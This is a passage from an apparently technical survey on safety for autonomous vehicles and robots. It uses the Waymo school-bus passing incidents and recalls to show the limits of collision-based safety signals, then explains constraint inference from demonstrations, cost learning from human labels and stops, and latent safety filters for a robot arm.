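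On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and away along the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries, but says similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

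The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. School Bus Fleet reported that five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and that Waymo declined.

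NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, defines the behaviour under investigation as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, or passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. The definition applies whether or not the vehicle makes contact with anything.

Waymo announced a recall two days later. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

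NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall filing of 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles and contains Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall required no further repair. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and reported in the filing that "No collisions occurred".

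The incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming bus that was picking up students. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had documented nine, Education Week (2026) reported.

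On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA noted that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

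Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If so, its later software may well have solved much of the problem. But citations are an incomplete measure, because by Waymo's own account the first known event did not lead to one, and most school buses stop running for the summer.

### A short rule that was hard to apply

A safety signal that adds 1 for each collision would have stayed at zero in all the school-bus incidents that Waymo described in its recall. That is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. If the 12 cited events were the only ones, zero collisions would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a collision risk as high as 22% per event. The real risk is surely far lower, but 12 passes without a collision are too few to show how much lower. The law forbids the pass itself, whether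 or not a collision follows.

Averages over distance are no more informative here, because most of the miles driven had no stopped school bus in them. Twelve citations in seven weeks, at two million miles a week, is about one for every 1.2 million miles. The failure rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a much better measure of whether the cars could follow the rule, and NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had.

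The rule is simple: a car must stay stopped until the bus turns off its lights and pulls in its stop arm. The original defect arose because this rule conflicted with another reasonable one, about keeping out of the way of buses, and the software prioritized the wrong one. Waymo's fix in effect changed the ranking. The correct ranking did not help on 12 January because the answer to the car's query was wrong, and any filter or cost function that relied on that answer would have let the car through.

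Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car did. An algorithm learning the rule from traffic on that street would have had mostly bad examples.

Other road situations pose the same kind of difficulty as school buses. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A police officer's gesture is harder to detect than a flashing light, and it can override the junction's usual rules.

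None of this shows how Waymo trains its software. There is no public evidence that the company trained on a collision cost, and the recall filing attributes the original defect to a change in prediction. Neither agency has published a cause for most of the incidents after the fix.

### The case for simple signals

Researchers keep using collision costs partly because they are easy to compute. A physics simulator already calculates contacts to move objects realistically, so adding the cost takes one line of code. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies for 500 million steps, and a person judging one step per second without sleeping would need almost 16 years to label a single such run. A learned judge would be much faster, but would add its own errors and more computation to every step.

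Simple signals are easy to check. Two engineers who read the same simulator log will agree on whether the robot touched the wall, but they might disagree about whether it moved in a frightening way. They can also find a bug in a simple cost function by reading a few lines of code. When a policy trained on a complicated learned cost behaves badly, it can be hard to tell whether the policy or the cost is at fault.

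A shared signal also makes comparisons possible. Researchers can rank eight algorithms on a benchmark only if all eight face the same cost signal, even a crude one. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says that Waymo's cars have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes and 91% fewer serious ones than human drivers. Waymo can make that comparison because crashes involving human drivers are recorded too. No comparable record exists of how often human drivers or self-driving cars frighten cyclists. When a robot has few collisions, evaluators still need to check whether it did anything useful, since a robot that barely moves rarely hits anything.

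Collisions include most of the worst things a vehicle can do. A car that runs people over is unsafe however well it drives otherwise, and a robot arm that strikes its owner has failed whether or not it completes its task. This is a good reason to keep a collision cost, with its own budget, in any training set-up and to add other constraints alongside it, but not to treat a cost of zero as proof of safety.

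Collisions come to light faster than illegal passes of school buses. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo reported the crash to the regulator the same day and said the child had minor injuries. A collision flag would have registered the crash immediately, whether or not any driver could have avoided it. Austin's school district could count illegal passes because it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

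## Inferring the constraint from demonstrations and human feedback

Someone who asks a friend to make toast doesn't add that the friend shouldn't break the plates. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of example to explain that people forget to give a robot such constraints because a human helper would already know them. The friend's behaviour still contains evidence of the constraint. If the fastest route to the toaster runs through a stack of plates and the friend walks around it, the friend must care about more than speed.

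Constraint inference, also called inverse constraint learning, uses an algorithm to infer safety constraints from a task's reward and recordings of a demonstrator, usually called the expert, doing the task safely. If another behaviour would have earned more reward, and the expert could have chosen it but never did, it probably breaks a constraint.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates constraint inference with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world it has a lion on it, which the simulator omits. A policy trained in the simulator therefore takes the lower bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one, and a learner can infer from this choice that the lower bridge is off limits without finding out why.

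A learner could also explain the detour with a penalty in the reward, but a penalty carries over less well to new situations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the shortest route earns a reward of 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. Either a ban on the shortest route or a penalty of 1.5, which lowers its reward to 8.5, would explain this choice. If the detour then gets longer and earns only 8, a policy trained with the penalty takes the shortest route, which is still worth 8.5, while a policy trained with the ban keeps to the detour.

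### From likelihoods to neural networks

Most of this research builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. In its model, the expert never takes a forbidden route and chooses each allowed route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

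Suppose the lower bridge has a reward of 2 and the upper bridge a reward of 1. Without a constraint, the expert would take the upper bridge about 27% of the time, so ten upper crossings in a row would have a probability of about two in a million. If the lower bridge is forbidden, the same ten crossings have a probability of 1. The algorithm adds forbidden states one at a time, each time choosing the state that most raises the probability of the demonstrations. This works only in a small, discrete environment with known dynamics.

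Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network that estimates whether an action in a given state is allowed. This let them work with simulated robots such as the four-legged Ant, whose state has 113 dimensions. The robots could run backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint limited how far back they could go. The learned policies matched the expert's reward and respected the limit. In a smaller test on a race track, an unconstrained policy earned more reward by stepping back and forth over one coin than by driving laps. A policy trained with a constraint inferred from an expert's laps drove laps instead.

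### The two-player procedure

Kim and colleagues set up constraint inference as a game between two parts of an algorithm, one that trains policies and one that picks constraints. Write J(π, r) for the average total reward of a policy π, J(π, c) for its average total cost under a constraint c, and π_E for the expert's policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with any constraint c from a chosen class, such as all linear functions of speed.
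2. Train a policy π to maximise J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c). This is an ordinary CMDP whose budget is the expert's own cost under c.
3. Pick the constraint that gives the largest gap J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over every policy trained so far. A small extra term keeps the choice from jumping about between rounds.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new constraint. After a set number of rounds, keep the constraint that does best on data held back for checking.

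The whole game has one objective, in which λ is the price of a unit of cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian:

max over c and λ > 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The policy reduces this difference by outperforming the expert, and the constraint increases it by assigning cost where the policy goes but the expert does not.

Suppose a kitchen robot must carry a tray from the hob to the table. In round one it has no constraint and drives across a wet patch that the expert always avoided, so step 3 puts a cost on the patch. In round two the robot squeezes past a child's high chair, where the expert never went, and step 3 adds a cost there. In round three the robot follows the expert's route and the gap closes. If step 3 used only the newest policy, it could drop the cost on the wet patch as soon as the robot stopped crossing it, and the robot would start crossing it again.

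Kim and colleagues prove that enough rounds will produce at least one constraint under which a reward-maximising policy earns at least as much as the expert and breaks the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert did. The proof doesn't require the learned constraint to equal the true one, or the expert to perform as well as is safely possible.

In Kim and colleagues' first experiments, a simulated ant had to keep its speed below 0.75 or stay on one side of a sloping line. The algorithm recovered both limits. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions, it no longer recovered them exactly, but the resulting policies got more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe. The experts were policies the researchers had trained with the true constraint, not people. The researchers also restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of speed in the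 speed task and of position in the other, so in the speed task the algorithm only had to find a threshold.

### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations show that the places the expert visited are safe, but give little information about other places. If two constraints differ only in states the expert never enters, no amount of data from that expert can distinguish them. The kitchen robot's demonstrations fit a ban on the wet patch, a ban on the whole left half of the kitchen, or a ban on everything except the expert's exact route.

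In practice, training risks producing the most restrictive constraint, which forbids everything the expert didn't do. Training usually includes a bonus for random behaviour, so the policy occasionally visits nearly every reachable state, and the most restrictive constraint separates it best from the expert. A robot with that constraint can do little beyond repeating the demonstrated task. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the network for forbidding too much. The penalty favours the smallest constraint that explains the expert's detour, but the true constraint may be larger. For example, the smallest constraint would leave out broken glass behind the sofa, where no efficient route would go.

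Kim and colleagues instead use demonstrations of several tasks in the same surroundings. Each task has its own reward and policy, but a single constraint has to fit them all. If the expert crosses the left half of the kitchen to reach the fridge, that half can't be off limits.

They tested this in a maze where the simulated ant could walk through walls but received a penalty for doing so. The maze is a ten-by-ten grid with 36 wall cells, and each of ten tasks ends at a different cell in the right-hand column. A network trained on one task found all 36 wall cells but also marked 15 of the 64 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. They also trained ten networks separately and treated a cell as a wall if any network marked it as one, which blocked all ten goals. A single network trained on all ten tasks together classified every cell correctly.

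Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder in general. Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it, but the condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. A hundred-cell grid with four possible moves would need 400, and each expert would have to give up reward because of the constraint. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems. Their weaker guarantee holds on average over new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, so demonstrations of cooking give no assurance about ironing. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks.

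These methods assume that the demonstrators obey the constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's model, forbidden behaviour has a probability of zero, so if one driver passes a stopped school bus, the model cannot include a ban on passing, however many other drivers stopped. Kim and colleagues' procedure tolerates some violations, because for a single task it sets the budget at the expert's own cost. But if the demonstrators pass one stopped bus in ten, the learned policy may do the same.

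The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 main algorithms, with versions for unpredictable surroundings, scarce demonstrations, unknown rewards and groups of experts who obey different constraints. Its most realistic test environment replays traffic recorded on German motorways, and the constraints to recover are a speed of at most 40 m/s and a gap of at least 20 metres. At 40 m/s, a car covers 20 metres in half a second. The RSS formula, with the braking and response values from the earlier example, would require a gap of about 130 metres. Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed gap can be too cautious or dangerously lax, depending on speed, traffic and weather. They add that most test beds are simulated, and that researchers have done little to test whether learned constraints carry over to real machines.

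### Why the learned constraint includes the braking distance

Qadri and colleagues prove that constraint inference recovers the unsafe set, meaning the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failure set inside it. Even perfect demonstrations of every task would therefore not reveal where a wall is.

The proof needs only one round of the game. The learner starts with no constraint, and the algorithm then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

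c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) are how often the learner and the expert visit s. Because of the bonus for random behaviour, the unconstrained learner visits every state at least occasionally. The expert never enters the unsafe set, because it always avoids failure. The proof assumes that the expert's behaviour is also random enough to reach every safe state sometimes. The score is therefore infinite throughout the unsafe set and finite everywhere else.

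The car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The learner might spend 2% of its time at that speed with 30 metres left, and the expert 1%, which gives that state a score of log 2, or about 0.7. The learner might spend 1% of its time at that speed with 9 metres left, and the expert none, which gives that state an infinite score, the same as if the car were already touching the wall.

The assumption about the expert is hard to satisfy. A person who always starts braking with 30 metres left never travels at 10 m/s with 15 metres left, although that would be safe. The learned set would include that state too. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of several tasks together cover more of the safe states, and that the proof still holds if the tasks share the same constraint and vehicle.

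Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and steering by up to 1.5 units, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. For each version, they trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' procedure. They also computed the true unsafe sets with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a grid of eight million points. The learned constraints resembled the computed sets and, like them, were larger for the sluggish car. They attributed the remaining errors to patchy coverage, which is hard to avoid because each extra task requires training another policy.

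For the agile car, the learned set was nearly the same as the obstacle. The distinction may have gone unnoticed because earlier experiments mostly used agile robots. The finding is also useful in practice, because reachability methods require a known failure set to compute the unsafe set, while constraint inference can approximate the unsafe set from safe demonstrations alone.

### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

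The drawback appears when an engineer reuses the constraint on a different machine. Suppose an algorithm learns it from the car that can stop in 10 metres, and the engineer installs it on a van that brakes half as hard and needs 20 metres.

A safety filter that uses an inferred constraint as its boundary treats everything outside that constraint as safe. This fails if the constraint was inferred for a car and the filter is used on a van that needs twice the distance to stop. The filter lets the van continue towards a wall at 10 m/s until about 10 metres remain, then orders full braking, and the van hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The constraint was correct for the car but contains no information about the van's longer stopping distance.

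The result is different if the engineer uses the constraint to train a new policy for the van. To stay out of the forbidden states, the van has to plan with its own brakes, so a well-trained policy starts braking at 20 metres, just as it would if the constraint specified only the wall's location. Qadri and colleagues expect a policy trained on a constraint taken from another system to be too cautious in some cases. For example, if the van's constraint is applied to the car, the car has to start braking at 20 metres when 10 would be enough. In a crowded space, the car may find no permitted route.

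Anwar and colleagues had earlier reported that learned constraints do transfer. They moved the limit learned from the Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a much simpler robot called Point, and both performed as well as an expert. Two simpler methods also kept the new robots within the limit, but ruled out so much else that the robots earned less reward than with no constraint. The success is compatible with the theorem because the limit was a fixed line on the ground. For Point, the researchers also retrained the network on position alone, so it couldn't represent a braking distance that grows with speed.

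Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With vehicles that stop in 10, 20 and 25 metres, the combined constraint still forbids the last 10 metres before the real wall, because even the most agile vehicle needs that distance to stop. They also suggest building constraints from features that don't depend on how the machine moves.

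### Learning a cost from labelled segments

A person can't easily demonstrate safe movement for a robot with a very different body, but can watch the robot and judge what it did. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method for learning a cost function from such judgements. After the robot practises, an evaluator watches some of its episodes. The software divides each episode into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

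The learner then has to infer which steps made the segment unsafe. The natural approach is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these to get the probability that the whole segment is safe. Over a long segment, the product gets close to zero, which makes training unstable. For example, a thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a segment probability of about 0.00004.

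Chirra and colleagues use a simpler substitute, a surrogate loss. They give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the individual steps. Many labels are wrong, because an unsafe segment can contain hundreds of harmless steps, but the errors go only one way. A truly unsafe state appears only in segments marked unsafe, while a safe state usually appears in both kinds. With enough data, the classifier's estimate that a state is safe approaches

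n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

where n_safe and n_unsafe count how often the state appears in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a stretch of open floor appears 300 times in safe segments and 100 times in unsafe ones. Its estimate is 300/400, or 0.75, so it is assigned a cost of 0. A doorway next to a staircase appears 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones, because robots that go through it often fall down the stairs. Its estimate is 40/100, or 0.4, so it is assigned a cost of 1, although standing in the doorway is harmless.

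The learned cost can therefore be too high, but it is never too low if the labels are correct and cover every state. Under those conditions, a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. The drawback is excess caution, which can reinforce itself because a policy that avoids the doorway collects no new evidence that the doorway is safe. Chirra and colleagues raised the budget to compensate, which improved reward in the task they tested. But the guarantee then holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, whose size the designer doesn't know.

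The method saves the evaluator's time by showing only episodes with enough states unlike those already labelled. The table compares policies trained on the learned cost with PPO-Lagrangian policies trained on the true cost. It reports the average of six runs for the learned cost but the best run for the true cost, so the comparison slightly favours the true cost.

| Task | Labels | Reward, learned cost | Reward, true cost | Safety, learned cost | Safety, true cost |
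|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer with a position limit | 647 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% of steps unsafe | 3.9% |
| Point robot in a bounded arena | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps unsafe | 0.4% |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 4,113 | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% of steps unsafe | 0.4% |
| Car driving to goals past obstacles | 3.9 million | 24.3 | 27.4 | Cost of 41.3, budget 40 | 41.7 |
| Point robot driving to goals past obstacles | 7.9 million | 24.7 | 26.2 | Cost of 35.1, budget 40 | 34.2 |

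The first three tasks needed one label per episode. In the last two, the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that a label for a long segment does little to identify the cause, so Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments. At one label a second, a person would need three months of nonstop work to provide 7.9 million labels. The method also needed single-step labels in a driving simulator, because an untrained car drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe.

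A script produced all of these labels by reading the simulator's true cost function and answering as a perfect evaluator would. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that people's feedback is noisier and leave tests with people to later work. A single labeling mistake would break the rule that unsafe states never appear in segments labeled safe. The experiments are good evidence that the learning method works, but they don't show whether people could supply the labels it needs.

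Labels have an advantage over demonstrations when the constraint has to transfer to another robot. In these obstacle tasks, the script marked collisions, which belong to the failure set, so the learned cost function did not include one robot's braking distance. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost function on the Point robot, using only its readings of the surroundings, and reused it for a four-legged robot called Doggo. In the task with obstacles, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 and had an average cost of 37.3 with the reused function, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 with the true one. These are averages over only three runs, which varied a lot.

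### Spreading one stop over the steps before it

People who supervise robots often press a stop button, which is simpler than labelling segments. The learner then receives a single cost of 1 at the last step of each unsafe episode, with no indication of which earlier decisions led to the stop. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread that cost over the whole episode.

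They train a network with a memory of earlier steps to predict, from the part of an episode it has received so far, whether the episode will end in a stop. The cost of each step is the change in this prediction. At the last step, the algorithm adds whatever is needed to make the total exactly 1 for a stopped episode and 0 for a safe one. An episode on a motorway might look like this:

| What the car does | Predicted chance of a stop | Cost of the step |
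|---|---|---|
| Cruises in an empty lane | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Speeds up behind a lorry | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Starts to pull out beside another car | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Keeps moving over | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Gets too close, and the supervisor stops it | 0.95 | 0.10 + 0.05 |

Most of the cost falls on the decision to pull out, where a plain stop signal would assign zero. If the car had pulled back into its lane, the prediction would have fallen and the later steps would have had negative costs. Every stopped episode still has a total cost of 1, so negative costs can't cancel out a failure, although they could in one of the distance penalties that He and colleagues tried.

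Gelo and colleagues prove that redistributing the cost doesn't change which policies stay within the budget or which policy is best, even if the network predicts badly, because the totals stay the same. Redistribution makes learning easier because the cost critic, which estimates future cost from each state, gets a signal at every step instead of one per stopped episode. The totals still come from the supervisor's stops, so they leave out any harm the supervisor failed to notice.

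The method learns from a fixed set of recordings and needs no further labels. Gelo and colleagues used 5,000 episodes in each of two simulations, one of motorway driving and one of a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. An automated rule stopped an episode when the car came within a set distance of another vehicle or the arm's tip entered the sphere. A person doing this instead would have had to watch all 5,000 episodes, which would take about 56 hours per simulation if each episode lasted 40 seconds.

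Violations fell roughly fivefold in the two simulations. The method also produced fewer violations than training on the raw stop signal or on a classifier of unsafe steps. In the driving test, the method's reward was not significantly different from that of a policy that ignored safety (p = 0.35), but with five runs per method, this is only weak evidence that safety did not reduce reward.

Gelo and colleagues simulated unreliable supervisors by moving each stop by up to 15 steps in either direction and, in a separate test, mislabeling 20% of the episodes. Violations rose less with their method than with the alternatives. But a person's errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Someone who reacts a second late does so nearly every time, which shifts the costs toward steps after the mistake.

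The network also learns which situations tend to come before a stop, not what causes the stop. If most of the recorded crashes happened in the overtaking lane, the network can assign a cost to being in that lane even when it is clear.

The meaning of a stop also depends on the supervisor. The rule for the robot arm responded only once the tip was inside the danger zone. A careful person would stop the arm earlier, when it seemed unable to turn away in time, and that moment depends on how quickly the arm can slow down. A cost learned from such stops would be specific to that arm, just as a constraint inferred from a car's demonstrations is specific to that car's brakes.

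## Recognising failures from camera images

A person can tell from a camera image that a bag of sweets has spilled without knowing how fast the robot arm was moving or how quickly it could have stopped. Image labels therefore describe the failure set without the braking distances included in constraints learned from safe demonstrations or a supervisor's stops. To act in time, the robot still needs the larger unsafe set, which contains the states from which it can no longer avoid a spill. Nakamura and colleagues approximate this set from recordings of the robot using what they call a latent safety filter, and several later filters build on their design.

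### From recordings to a failure classifier

In the main experiment, a Franka robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The researchers first recorded the arm at 15 frames a second with two cameras, one on its wrist and one facing the table. Of the 1,300 recordings, 1,000 show random movements, 150 show a person steering the arm to pick up the bag safely, and 150 show the person spilling the sweets.

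They then trained a world model on these recordings. Its encoder turns each pair of camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the scene, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from recent ones and the robot's actions. They used DINOv2, an existing general-purpose image network, as the encoder and left it unchanged. DINOv2 divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. They trained only the transition model, which learned from the recordings how the scene changes, so nobody had to write down how a soft bag bends or how sweets roll.

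The next step was labelling. A person went through each recording and picked out the frame at which the spill became visible. Every earlier frame counted as safe and every later one as a failure. A small neural network, the failure classifier, then learned to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Its training loss is

L = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failure images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

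where δ is a small positive margin. With δ = 0.5, a safe image that scores 0.8 adds nothing to the loss, one that scores 0.2 adds 0.3, and one that the classifier mistakes for a failure, with a score of −0.4, adds 0.9. For failure images the signs are reversed, so a score of −0.6 adds nothing. Without the margin, a classifier that gave every image a score of 0 would have a perfect loss. Averaging the safe and failed images separately keeps the failures from being swamped when they are rare.

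### Computing the unsafe set inside the world model

The classifier alone would make a poor filter because, like a collision flag, it responds too late. The filter therefore needs a second score, V, which satisfies the reachability equation

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)]}

Here z′ is the latent state the world model predicts after an action, and E is the average over its predictions if they involve chance. V is the worst classifier score the robot will get from z onward if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, z is in the unsafe set.

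Suppose the classifier gives a score of −0.9 to a spilled bag and 0.8 to a bag that the arm has just yanked up by its closed end, with every sweet still inside. If every action after the yank leads to the spill, the yanked bag has V = min{0.8, −0.9} = −0.9. A bag at rest on the table scores 0.9, and the arm can keep it there by holding still, so its V is also 0.9. The filter can reject the yank while the bag is still on the table, because the yank leads to a state with V = −0.9.

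The cost critic in PPO-Lagrangian adds up future costs, whereas V keeps only the worst score, much as "always" does in temporal logic. A long safe stretch therefore cannot make up for one spill.

A computer can solve the equation on a grid for a system with two or three dimensions. The latent state in the simulated tests has 544 dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated V by reinforcement learning. One network estimates V, and another, the safety policy, learns to choose the action that leads to the highest V. Both train entirely on the world model's predictions, starting from real images in the recordings, so their training causes no further real spills. In the car experiment described below, each predicted sequence lasted only 25 steps, because errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. The researchers also added a discount factor of 0.9999, which gives the equation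 a single solution.

While the robot runs, another policy or a person proposes an action. The world model predicts the resulting latent state, and the filter allows the action if V at that state is above a threshold ε. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over for that step. In theory ε could be zero, but the researchers used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors in V.

### Tests on a car and on toppling blocks

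The researchers first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. A simulated car travels at 1 m/s, can steer left, steer right or go straight, and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres. Its tightest turning circle has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading for the obstacle's centre must start turning about half a metre before the edge. They computed the true unsafe set on a grid and compared it with two learned filters. One used the car's exact position and heading, and the other used a small camera image and the heading.

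The filter with full information had an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no errors, and the image filter had 0.984. The image filter mistook unsafe states for safe ones in 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the filter with full information, but it mistook safe states for unsafe ones in 2.1%, compared with 0.8%. From 250 starting points where a crash was still avoidable, the image filter's safety policy avoided one 240 times, and the policy with full information did so 246 times. A camera can therefore replace exact measurements with little loss of performance, at least when the environment is this simple and the 2,000 training recordings cover it well.

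In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier responded only at step 28, when they were down.

The arm's ordinary policy had trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but still toppled them often. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, a filter from the CMDP tradition. SQRL uses the same world model and classifier, but estimates the risk of a future violation and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen limit. The table shows the results of 50 runs for each method.

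| Method | Lifted the green block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's risk limit led to three fewer failures in 50 runs but left the arm unable to finish most of its tasks. The latent filter did better on every measure. The researchers conclude that the filter is also less sensitive to its settings, but this is harder to judge because they report its results at only one threshold. The filter cut topplings from 18 runs to 10, but with so few runs, a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight if the runs were independent.

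### The bag of sweets

The researchers first let a person steer the real arm. When the person gripped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement and the sweets stayed in. When the person moved the bag from side to side with the same grip, the filter slowed the motion but allowed it. The filter did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

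For a more controlled test, they trained a policy to imitate 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening from the inside, so nothing fell out during the demonstrations, and the policy learned a grip that spills an open bag. They ran it 15 times with the filter and 15 times without, counting only runs in which the arm grasped the bag.

They report 63.6% fewer violations with the filter. Their spill rate without it, 73.4%, corresponds to 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, there were 4 spills in 15 runs, which matches the reported reduction. (They print the filtered rate as 26.4%, but 4 in 15 is 26.7%.) Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.03, which is reasonable evidence that the filter helped, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

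The spills were also much smaller with the filter. Three of the four involved a single sweet, and in the fourth the policy lost 24% of the bag, whereas without the filter it frequently lost around 85%. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which gripped the bag by the middle. One sweet fell out in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

### What people still have to supply

The method spares an engineer from writing a formula for a spill, but a person still has to provide three other things.

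The lead researcher spent about 2.5 hours labelling the recordings, or seven seconds per recording. This was quick because spilled sweets stay spilled, so one frame was enough to label a whole recording. Recordings of a robot briefly swinging a knife past someone's face would need labels for the start and end of each dangerous moment. People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Nakamura and colleagues counted one fallen sweet, while a later rice-pouring experiment allowed five grains. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could do the labelling, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) has a model judge short image sequences against a written constraint.

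The recordings have to include failures, because the world model can only predict outcomes similar to those it has learned from. For sweets, this means recording 150 spills, which are easy to clean up. Engineers can't record 150 cases of a robot dropping a patient, so for such harms they would need simulations, dummies or a method that works without examples of failure. Constraint inference, by contrast, needs only safe demonstrations.

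Someone also has to choose the threshold ε. If it is too low, errors in V let dangerous actions through, and if it is too high, the safety policy often interrupts harmless ones. The filter has no formal guarantee at any setting, because the world model, the classifier and V are all learned and their errors can compound.

### Dangers missing from the recordings

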